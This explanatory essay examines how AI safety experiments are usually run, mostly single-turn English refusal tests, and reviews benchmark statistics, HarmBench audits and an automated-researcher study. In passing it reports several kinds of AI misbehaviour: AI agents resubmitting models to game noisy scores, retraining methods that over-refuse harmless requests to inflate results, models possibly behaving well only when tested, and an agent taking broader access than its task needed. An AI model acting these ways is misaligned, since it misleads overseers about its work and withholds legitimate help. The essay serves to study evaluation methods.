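# The typical alignment experiment and the questions it leaves unasked

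## The parts of an alignment experiment

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Many alignment experiments now study large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In many of these experiments, researchers send a chat model harmful requests one at a time and count how many it refuses. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes most safety evaluations of language models in roughly this way.

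### An invented experiment

Suppose a university group wants to know how safe an open chat model is. The group and its numbers are fictional, but every part of its experiment is typical.

The group starts by downloading the model, which is "open" because its developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer has already put the model through safety training, a late stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests while staying useful for other tasks. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), developers commonly use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, such as a polite refusal after a harmful question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, and training makes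 the kind that people prefer more likely.

Next the group takes 100 requests from a public collection, all in English and each a sentence or two long, for things like a phishing email. Software sends them to the model one by one. It places a system prompt before each request, which is a standing instruction from the model's operator that ordinary users don't normally see. Here it is a stock line telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The model writes one reply to each request. One user message and one reply make up a turn, so this is a single-turn test. Nobody asks a follow-up question, and the model keeps no memory of one request when it receives the next.

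A judge then labels the 100 replies. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry", or another language model with written instructions. In this experiment it is a language model, and it labels 95 of the replies as refusals. The group reports a refusal rate of 95% in a paper with the word "alignment" in its title.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

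Write $N$ for the number of harmful requests. For reply $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the judge calls it a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the reply gave the harmful result and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The invented experiment doesn't use a jailbreak, so the request alone counts as the attack.

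A reply can be harmless without being a refusal, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests. Of the other five replies, three contain a usable phishing email, one misunderstands the question and one explains how to recognise phishing. The attack success rate is then 3%, and the two rates add up to 98%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) allows for this by sorting replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe output. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) gives its judge a category for replies that engage with a request but leave out the harmful part. Other papers count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their two rates add up to 100% by definition.

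The refusal rate and the attack success rate can also add up to more than 100%. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports both rates for eight small chat models on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful English requests, with no jailbreak applied. Qwen3-8B refused 98.3% of the requests and had an attack success rate of 1.0%, so at least 0.7% of its replies neither refused nor did harm. Pangu-Embedded-7B, run in its reasoning mode, refused 86.2% and had an attack success rate of 25.0%. Those figures add up to 111.2%, so at least 11.2% of its replies counted as both refusals and successful attacks. A reply can open with an apology and then supply the material anyway, or one of the two labels can be wrong. A reader who had only the refusal rate would have guessed an attack success rate of about 14%.

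### What the experiment held fixed

The group made a series of choices, most of them without much thought, before it sent the first request. Each choice sets the level of a dimension, which is a feature of the experiment that could have been different.

| Dimension | Level in the invented experiment | Some other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one open chat model | a larger, closed or reasoning model |
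| Language | English | another language, perhaps a low-resource one (with little text available for training) |
| Turns | one | a conversation in which later messages depend on earlier replies |
| Tools | none | a browser, a code runner, a payment function |
| Deployment variant | the weights as downloaded, with a stock system prompt | a compressed or further fine-tuned copy, another system prompt |
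| Metric | refusal rate | attack success rate, harmful actions carried out, refusals of harmless requests |

A chat model without tools, given one English prompt per test and scored by whether it refuses: that combination is the default setup.

Tools change the experiment more than the table suggests. A model that can act through tools is an agent, and it works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and using the whole history to choose the next action. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) formally contrasts the single-turn model, which produces one output and receives no feedback, with the agent, which produces a sequence of steps whose safety nobody can judge from one step alone. For example, looking up a colleague's address is harmless unless the person requesting it asked three steps earlier how to frighten her.

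"Deployment variant" covers the differences between the tested model and the deployed one. Companies compress models to save memory, fine-tune them for a particular job, or place them in a scaffold, the software that splits up tasks, calls tools and passes text between model calls. Even details that few papers report can matter. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the same automated jailbreak against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, under slightly different settings, any of which a careful researcher might have picked. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended format, on 71% after they stored the model's weights at lower precision, and on 47% when they left out the system message.

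### What the 95% supports

The result describes only these 100 replies. To generalize to similar requests, the group has to treat its 100 as a random sample of them. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty this adds, and they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from yes-or-no outcomes. For 95 refusals out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 98%. A rival model that refused 90 of the same requests might well be just as good. Beyer and colleagues also report that public safety datasets typically hold 100 to 500 prompts and that few papers give an interval.

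The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were chosen. It would be just as narrow if the model failed every request in Swahili. It also ignores how much replies to the same request can vary, because the test uses only one reply per request. Researchers usually have the model pick the most probable next word at every step, which makes the test repeatable, but a deployed chatbot picks with some randomness. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which frontier models complied with an unchanged prompt once researchers had sampled enough replies.

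The 95% also doesn't measure how much harm the model would do in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and objects that their reporting confuses resistance to specific prompts with general safety. It suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has a refusal rate of 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate and toxicity. Weighting the failures by how often each subject appeared in a collection of real chats gives roughly one unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate and toxicity. This estimate accounts for how often people make the requests, which the refusal rate leaves out, but it is rough because it assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's.

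And the group never tried a harmless request. A model that answers everything with an apology would score 100%.

### Why separate tests don't add up

The group might then repeat the test in another language, and again with the model running as an agent. Any harmful request that the model does not refuse counts as a failure. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented failure rates | English | Other language |
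|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5% | 20% |
| Agent | 30% | not tested |

Changing the language raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points from 5%, and adding tools raised it by 25. If the effects add, the agent working in the other language should fail on 5 + 15 + 25 = 45% of requests, but that combination has to be tested to find out whether it does.

The two changes might share a cause. Perhaps safety training mostly taught the model to react to requests that look like English chat. Becoming an agent would already take away most of that protection, the switch of language would have little left to remove, and the empty cell might hold 32%. Or the model might have two partial safeguards, where the loss of either is tolerable and the loss of both is not, and the cell might hold 80%. Statisticians call this dependence of one effect on the level of another dimension an interaction. With $p_{00}$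 for the failure rate when neither thing has changed, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for one change each and $p_{11}$ for both, its size is

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

which comes to −13 percentage points in the first story and +35 in the second.

Even the prediction of 45% depends on a choice to add the two increases in failure rate. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, discuss the same problem in medical trials that test two drugs alone and together. They point out that the absence of an interaction on one scale of measurement implies an interaction on another. In the invented table, the other language multiplies the failure rate by 4 and tools multiply it by 6, so a researcher who expected the multipliers to combine would predict 120%, which is impossible. One who worked with odds (failures divided by refusals) would predict about 67%. All three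 predictions use the same three measured failure rates, which don't determine which scale is right.

Filling in the cell takes a lot of data. With 100 independent requests in each of the four cells, and a true rate of 45% in the last, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about ±16 percentage points, so the −13 in the first story would be hard to distinguish from zero. Walter and Belo note that medical trials of this design are also often too small to detect interactions. The number of cells also grows quickly as dimensions are added, and five dimensions with two levels each make 32 cells.

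Real interactions occur even within English chat. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested a system prompt that cast the model as a safety monitor. The prompt raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The paper also tested such prompts on two models that had been further trained on a reasoning model's output, which had wiped out their earlier safety training. Those two refused nothing, whatever the system prompt. The effect was 17.7 points in one kind of model and zero in the other, and a paper that had tested only one kind would have reported that number as the effect of the prompt.

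### Alignment and refusal

Hu and colleagues also had "alignment" in their title, and they measured the safety part of it by counting refusals. The usual definitions of alignment are much wider. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a system as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends, even if it fails for lack of ability. Both definitions concern what a model is disposed to do across all sorts of situations, while refusing harmful requests is only one behaviour.

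Much of the literature nevertheless infers the disposition directly from the behaviour. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of safety alignment as making models refuse harmful requests. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) treats a higher refusal rate on harmful prompts as stronger safety alignment. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, argues that such work often reflects a "thin" conception of alignment, which puts compliance with formal policy ahead of what a refusal means in its context.

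This step has some basis. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a model that complies with one has not behaved as intended in that instance, though the fault lies in its ability if it failed to understand the request. Inferring from refusals that a model is aligned is much weaker, because quite different dispositions would produce the same 95 refusals. The model might be reluctant to help with harm in general. It might have learned to refuse when certain words appear. Xue and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to react to cues in the training requests, including harmless ones, and that this is why safety-trained models refuse innocent questions. Or the model might behave well when a prompt looks like a test, a possibility that Beyer and colleagues take seriously for more capable models. These three models get the same score in the default setup, but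 they behave differently when somebody changes the language, extends the conversation or gives the model a task to carry out.

Agents that use tools can fail in ways that have nothing to do with refusal. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) compares two agents that complete the same legitimate task, one with a tool that reaches a single folder and the other with a tool that reaches the user's whole account. Neither agent refused or should have, but the second took more power than the task needed.

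## How common the default setup is and why researchers keep using it

Three literature reviews have each counted how often some features of the default setup appear, but none has counted how often they all appear together. One review covers benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule), another covers public datasets, and the third covers conference papers. For each feature counted, most of the work reviewed uses the default.

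### Three counts

Yu and colleagues collected their 210 safety benchmarks by searching the titles and abstracts of papers from major AI conferences and a preprint server for words like "safety", "bias" and "red teaming". They read the papers and coded each benchmark by hand. Of the 210, 143 (68%) test a model with a single question and answer, and 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only score. Most (186, or 89%) use fixed data prepared in advance, and 170 (81%) test only for predefined risks, such as toxic language or a known list of jailbreaks.

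These percentages are rough. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks in batches until new practices stopped appearing, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a reasonable way to find out what practices exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and they call their counts indicative. Their definition of safety is also broad enough to include tests of self-driving systems, which have no conversational turns to count.

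"Single-turn" is coded more strictly than in everyday use and excludes tests that give the model context or several trials. That is presumably why JailbreakBench and HarmBench, another standard set of jailbreak tests, are not coded as single-turn, although a researcher can use either to send one message and read one reply. The "pass or fail" category is broad enough to include benchmarks that label answers as biased or unbiased and never count refusals.

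Unlike Yu and colleagues, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) recorded which languages datasets use. Their review, *SafetyPrompts*, covers 144 public text datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. They first listed 44 on a website, then received 51 more from other researchers and found the last 49 by following references. English is the only language in 113 of the datasets (78.5%). Ten are only in Chinese, five are each in a single other language, and the remaining 16 combine English with at least one other language. The most multilingual dataset covers 106 languages, with test cases machine-translated from English.

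A third review, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), counted papers, which is closer to counting experiments. It searched abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for "safe" or "safety", annotated nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. The first two columns of numbers below come from the review, and the other two are calculated from them.

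| Year | English only | Other papers | Difference | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues write that the gap grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. These figures are differences between paper counts, and the English-only papers themselves numbered 6 and 118. The table suggests a milder conclusion than their claim that the language gap is widening, because the difference grew mainly as a result of growth in the whole field. The English-only share barely moved between 2023 and 2024, and the table has only 31 papers from 2020 to 2022, too few to show a trend.

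Over all five years the share is 78%, almost exactly what Röttger and colleagues found for datasets. This agreement is partly to be expected, since 68 of the 144 datasets were also ACL publications. Yong and colleagues chose ACL because they expected it to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine learning conferences, so the share elsewhere may be higher.

The annotators found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language studied, and they had to look up the datasets to identify it. Every paper that covers another language, or several, names the languages it covers.

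### How often the features occur together

None of this gives the share of experiments that use the default setup, because each review takes one feature at a time. Yu and colleagues do publish a table with the codes for every benchmark, but they report no joint count. Their totals still put limits on one. Since 143 benchmarks are single-turn and 166 use pass or fail scores, and there are only 210 in all, at least 99 must do both. For all four features the minimum is

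$$143 + 166 + 186 + 170 - 3 \times 210 = 35$$

and the maximum is 143, the smallest of the four totals. So somewhere between 17% and 68% of the benchmarks are single-turn tests on fixed data, for known risks, with a pass or fail score. If the features were unrelated, the figure would be about 39%. They are probably related (a list of known risks is easy to turn into a fixed list of prompts), which would push it higher.

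Even an exact joint count from that table would be incomplete, because the table has no column for language, tools or deployment variant. The count can't simply be multiplied by the 78.5% of datasets in English, because that figure describes a different collection. The closest thing to a combined estimate is a specialist judgement from Beyer and colleagues, who describe the commonly used jailbreak and over-refusal datasets (the latter check whether models refuse harmless requests) as generally made up of short, single-turn prompts in English only.

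A bigger problem is that the number of benchmarks and datasets doesn't show how many experiments use them. A hundred papers might use one dataset and none might use another. Röttger and colleagues checked which datasets developers used to test safety in 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported no safety evaluation for 13 of them. Of the other 16, 11 were tested on the developer's own undisclosed data. Only 14 of the public datasets were used for any of the releases, and the two most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Neither measures refusals. At least as of 2024, the default setup was more common in research papers than in companies' published release tests.

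The invented experiment in the previous section tested a single model, which is less typical than the rest of its setup. None of the three reviews counts models per paper, but comparisons of several are easy to find. The few-shot study quoted in that section tested eight small models. Yu and colleagues reproduce published refusal rates for at least 20 models on AIR-Bench 2024, a single-turn benchmark of requests that laws or company policies treat as harmful. Testing more models helps, because a result that holds for eight is less likely to be a quirk of one. But all the models in the AIR-Bench comparison faced the same kind of test, so it can't show whether their ranking would stay the same if the language changed or tools were added.

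### Why researchers keep using it

Researchers keep using the default setup partly because they often build new tests from old ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from earlier datasets, up from 10 of the 43 published in 2023. They read this as a sign that the field is maturing, but reuse also carries choices made years ago into new tests. Someone who samples 200 requests from an English dataset of one-line questions has chosen English and single-turn conversations without having to think about either.

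Researchers also want their results to be comparable. A new defence has to beat the old one, so they test it on the same requests that were used to test the old one. Beyer and colleagues note that even the leading companies, which have large internal test sets, report results on public ones so that others can compare them with academic work.

In practice, papers share a format more often than they share test data, which limits how well their results can be compared. Röttger and colleagues found 26 safety datasets across nine popular benchmark collections, and 17 of them appeared in only one collection. Papers that do share a dataset often test different parts of it. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, often with no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

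Researchers also keep using the default setup because variations take more compute. A language model runs its calculations once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and each run is called a forward pass. A plain request with a 500-token reply therefore takes about 500 passes, plus those used by the judge. GCG, a widely used automated jailbreak, takes 256,000 passes per request with its standard settings, according to Beyer and colleagues, or roughly 500 times as many. A less demanding automated attack still needs up to 60,000. A university group with enough compute to attack 100 English requests may not have enough to repeat the attacks in Swahili, and again in a five-turn conversation.

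Testing in more languages takes labour as well as computing. Beyer and colleagues point out that people who speak the language have to write good test requests, that developers train and check judge models mostly on English, and that somebody has to read a sample of replies to see whether the judge got them right. Models also differ in which languages they support, so a fair comparison may not be possible. These difficulties fit what Röttger and colleagues found about who makes the datasets. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the papers' own authors. Of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets, 16 are in the United States.

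Researchers also prefer small open models for practical reasons. GCG needs access to the weights, and so does any experiment that retrains the model. Open weights also remain available and unchanged, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model behind a web service, so experiments on open models are easier to replicate. But this preference draws research away from the models people use most. When Röttger and colleagues took their list of leading models from a public ranking in July 2024, the best open model was 14th.

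None of the three reviews measures how much of the default setup is simply convention. The best hint is that 50.6% of English-only papers never mention English, since people tend not to report a choice they didn't notice making. Convention would also explain the practice of having the model pick its most probable next word at every step, which Beyer and colleagues describe as dominant and convenient but unrealistic.

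Publishing may also discourage work outside English. Among the papers that Yong and colleagues reviewed, 25% of those on a single non-English language appeared in workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences, compared with 17% of those on English. In a May 2025 preprint, they took this to suggest that non-English work faces a higher barrier at the conferences. The published version offers that as one possible reason and says another is that workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research. The more cautious wording is right, because only 49 of the papers go beyond English and the difference comes to four papers at most. The difference also doesn't show how many papers the conferences rejected.

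### The case for the default setup

Some of these reasons are also good arguments for the default setup. An experiment is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes, and the default setup makes it easy to hold everything else constant. The AIR-Bench results that Yu and colleagues reproduce include four successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which refused 63.5%, 63.1%, 52.5% and 44.0% of the requests. Researchers could detect this decline, whatever its cause, because every version received the same prompts. If they had improvised new conversations for each version, people might have disagreed about whether the conversations had become harder.

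The setup also catches gross failures, even in a small, simple experiment. In the same results, DBRX Instruct, an open model, refused 25.3% of the requests and Claude 3 Sonnet refused 84.7%. A difference that large would be clear with only 100 requests per model, where the 95% intervals would run from about 17% to 35% and from about 76% to 91%. Beyer and colleagues mostly argue for bigger datasets, but they agree that a small one can show that a method works if the effect is large enough, and that it lets people without much computing power try out ideas quickly. They cite a study that needed only 50 requests to show that attacks tailored to each model succeed very often.

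A bad result in the default setup is also more informative than a good one. If a model explains how to commit fraud when someone asks it in one plain English sentence, it has failed under about the most ordinary conditions there are, and good behavior in a longer conversation would not make up for that. A good result doesn't show how the model would behave under other conditions. Still, the default setup is hard to object to as a first screen.

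Controlled comparisons depend on the judge treating all models alike, and it may not. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 24% depending on which model had written the reply, even though the four models in one comparison were all derived from the same model. Such a bias could explain a ten-point difference between two models but would not explain a 60-point one.

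The broadest argument for the default setup is that science often progresses despite flawed measures. Beyer and colleagues cite image generation, where the pictures kept improving even though researchers criticised the standard scores for years. They also cite the decade-long attempt to make image classifiers resistant to deliberately altered pictures, which has largely failed, partly because faulty tests made weak defences look strong. The refusal rate is probably closer to the second case, since a model can raise it simply by refusing more.

 

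### Automated researchers and the tests they trained against

If progress on benchmarks meant little outside them, a method tuned to raise benchmark scores should fail on a different kind of test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this, done as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a small open model, got its code past an automated monitor, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score.

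The failures included giving in to jailbreaks, deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in the material it is processing. Each had three to five benchmarks, with scores running from 0 to 1. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

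so a model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root. The total drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by mastering one test and ignoring the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

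The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues show that the figure for jailbreaks was 67%. The agents could search this way because scoring a method took few resources, and they produced 1,601 methods in all. On the seven failures for which human safety researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the humans could not revise theirs after seeing a score.

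Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on benchmarks they had hidden from the agents, one for each of the ten failures. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were quite different from the ones the agents had worked on. The prompt injection benchmark had the model act as an agent with tools, and the sycophancy benchmark had a user push back over several turns. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

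The last test was an open-ended audit using Petri. Another language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The retrained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. This is good evidence for the default setup's defenders, because nobody had used the audits to choose the methods.

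The benchmark gains carried over to the audits to very different degrees. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the winning method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the later benchmark gains seem to have improved audit results little or not at all. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, and they treat the pattern as an open question.

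The study also supports using several benchmarks rather than one. Chen and colleagues repeated the jailbreak experiment with three teams of agents, each of which saw scores from a single benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, respectively. On the refusal tests that a team hadn't seen, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 in either direction. With prompt injection, a method that closed 71% of the gap on its one benchmark closed 2% on another and made the model worse on a third. Many papers that propose a defence are in the same position as these teams if they tune and test it on the same dataset.

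Those teams also found the shortcut of making the model refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made it refuse too many harmless ones. Without this check, the disqualified methods would have looked best, because they closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the methods that passed. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Noise could also produce a winning score, because the benchmarks had only about 200 test examples on average. A monitor caught 39 attempts at cheating, of which 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reached the top three in its ranking. Human researchers do much the same thing when they run a small test several times and report the best result.

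The experiment doesn't cover the whole default setup. Several of the benchmark suites already went beyond single prompts, including one built on text-adventure games, and none of the follow-up tests were designed to change the language. In the jailbreak audit, the auditor was instructed to send one disguised harmful request, so the audit was a weak test of harm that builds up over a conversation. When Chen and colleagues moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they dropped the public benchmarks and had the agent optimise directly against Petri audits, reasoning that people already use frontier models as agents. The retrained model closed 65% of the gap on those audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

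## HarmBench and what a refusal rate measures

The jailbreak benchmarks in that experiment each consist of a list of harmful requests and are scored by attack success rate, a format that became standard in 2023 and 2024.

### Two lists of harmful requests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench to test an automated jailbreak. The benchmark has 500 harmful instructions, plus 500 harmful texts that an attacker tries to make the model write word for word. The main measure was the attack success rate. An attack on an instruction counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry it out.

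Commercial models of the time already refused most of these instructions when no jailbreak was used. In a test on 388 of the instructions, GPT-4 complied with 8.0%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and two Claude models with none. These low rates suited a paper about jailbreaks, because the attack caused nearly all of any further compliance. They also mean that a refusal rate near 100% on plain AdvBench requests doesn't distinguish a new model from those of 2023.

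Other papers used the attack success rate too, but calculated it in different ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine testing procedures in earlier work. They showed that when a program judges replies by searching for certain phrases, changing the maximum length of the reply can change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark fixed the length at 512 tokens and came with its own judges, and they used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models. It has 110 items with images and 400 in text alone:

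| Type | Items | Request | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | a short, self-contained harmful request | a judge model decides whether the reply does the harmful thing or clearly tries to |
| Contextual | 100 | a harmful request about a passage that comes with it, such as a profile of a voter | as above |
| Copyright | 100 | a request to reproduce protected text | a program checks whether the protected text appears in the reply |

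HarmBench includes contextual items because a search engine can't easily answer them. In a small check, a member of the team spent ten minutes on Google with 20 requests from each of several lists. Half of the AdvBench requests were searchable, but none of the contextual ones were. Mazeika and colleagues also removed or rewrote requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, so HarmBench mostly avoids the grey area between harmless and harmful.

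A model can't pass a standard HarmBench item through incompetence, because malicious code counts as a success for the attacker even if it doesn't work. But it can pass a copyright item if it never memorised the text and so can't reproduce it. Across model families of different sizes, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance to attack, except on copyright, where the largest models failed more often. They suspected that the smaller ones were unable to recite the material.

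### A psychometric audit

Averaging the 400 items gives one number, which people often read as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. That reading is justified only if the number has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether it does, using methods from psychometrics, the science of testing people.

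The data covered 81 models and came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Three other datasets on the leaderboard could plausibly measure the same tendency, but their average pass rates, between 0.92 and 0.94, were too high to distinguish the models. HarmBench had a pass rate of 0.67. Two language models had scored each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the safest score. This left 398 usable items.

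They analysed the passes and failures with item response theory, which psychometricians use to separate how able a student is from how hard the questions are. In its basic form,

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's level of the trait, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model one unit above the difficulty passes with a probability of 73% if $a_j$ is 1, and 95% if $a_j$ is 3. To allow for $d$ traits, the formula adds up a term for each:

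$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\Big)$$

If one trait is behind the scores, extra traits shouldn't improve predictions much. Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times with different splits. The measure of error was the held-out log-loss,

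$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_m$$

where $M$ is the number of hidden results and $p_m$ is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The first row and the last column below are calculated from the published figures, and the last column converts each log-loss into an average probability (a geometric mean).

| Prediction | Log-loss | Average probability given to the actual result |
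|---|---|---|
| a 67% chance of passing, for every model and item | 0.634 | 53% |
| one trait, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| two unnamed traits | 0.287 | 75% |
| three named traits: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| seven named traits, one per subject (cybercrime, harassment and so on) | 0.255 | 77% |

The version with three named traits beat the best one-trait version in all five splits, so one trait is too few. But one trait plus item difficulty accounts for most of the improvement from a blind guess to the best prediction. The estimated traits also correlate with each other, at 0.785 for standard and contextual items, 0.451 for standard and copyright items, and 0.603 for contextual and copyright items.

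Copyright is a separate case because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised. Two models could each score 75% by passing 300 of the 400 items. One refuses every dangerous request but recites all 100 protected texts. The other is too small to have memorised any of the texts, so it passes the copyright items, but it fails 100 of the remaining 300, including requests for help with cybercrime.

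With the copyright items removed, two traits still predicted better than one, scoring 0.278 against 0.293, but this smaller gap is less reliable. The one-trait score comes from the basic formula above, which scored 0.470 on the full data, while a simpler version that gives every item the same $a_j$ scored 0.330. Judging by the published fit statistics, the basic formula did worse even on the results used to fit it. That shouldn't happen, because setting all its $a_j$ equal would give the simpler version. The fitting procedure probably missed the best settings, and it may have missed them again without the copyright items.

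Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If HarmBench measured one trait, models with the same level of it should do equally well on each item, whoever made them. Matched models from the two companies performed differently on 13 of the 398 items. That number fell to one when the researchers matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, though they warn that this matching could also hide real differences between the companies.

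The audit therefore shows that the HarmBench score, as HELM calculates it, doesn't measure a single trait called refusal. Models may still have a general reluctance to help with harm, which would explain why those that do well on standard items also tend to do well on contextual ones. The number of traits also remains unsettled, since assuming three predicts about as well as assuming seven. A pass meant that the judges found the reply safe, whether or not the model refused. Stewart and colleagues note that HarmBench's own judges might have produced a different pattern.

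A much broader comparison also casts doubt on whether refusal is a single trait. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models similarly. The correlations between refusal benchmarks were often weak, and some were close to zero or negative. In a subset of benchmarks on refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. The important difference in format was whether a language model judged the responses.

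### The same replies under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scoring from the effect of the prompts. They took five safety benchmarks, all of which draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, and split each into a set of prompts and a scorer (the judge model with its instructions and its threshold for "unsafe"). Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers rated each reply, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

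The clearest example is a set of prompts called ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What makes a reply unsafe | Share of replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | it gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | it doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | it raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | it scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy | about 29% |
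| JailbreakBench | it contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

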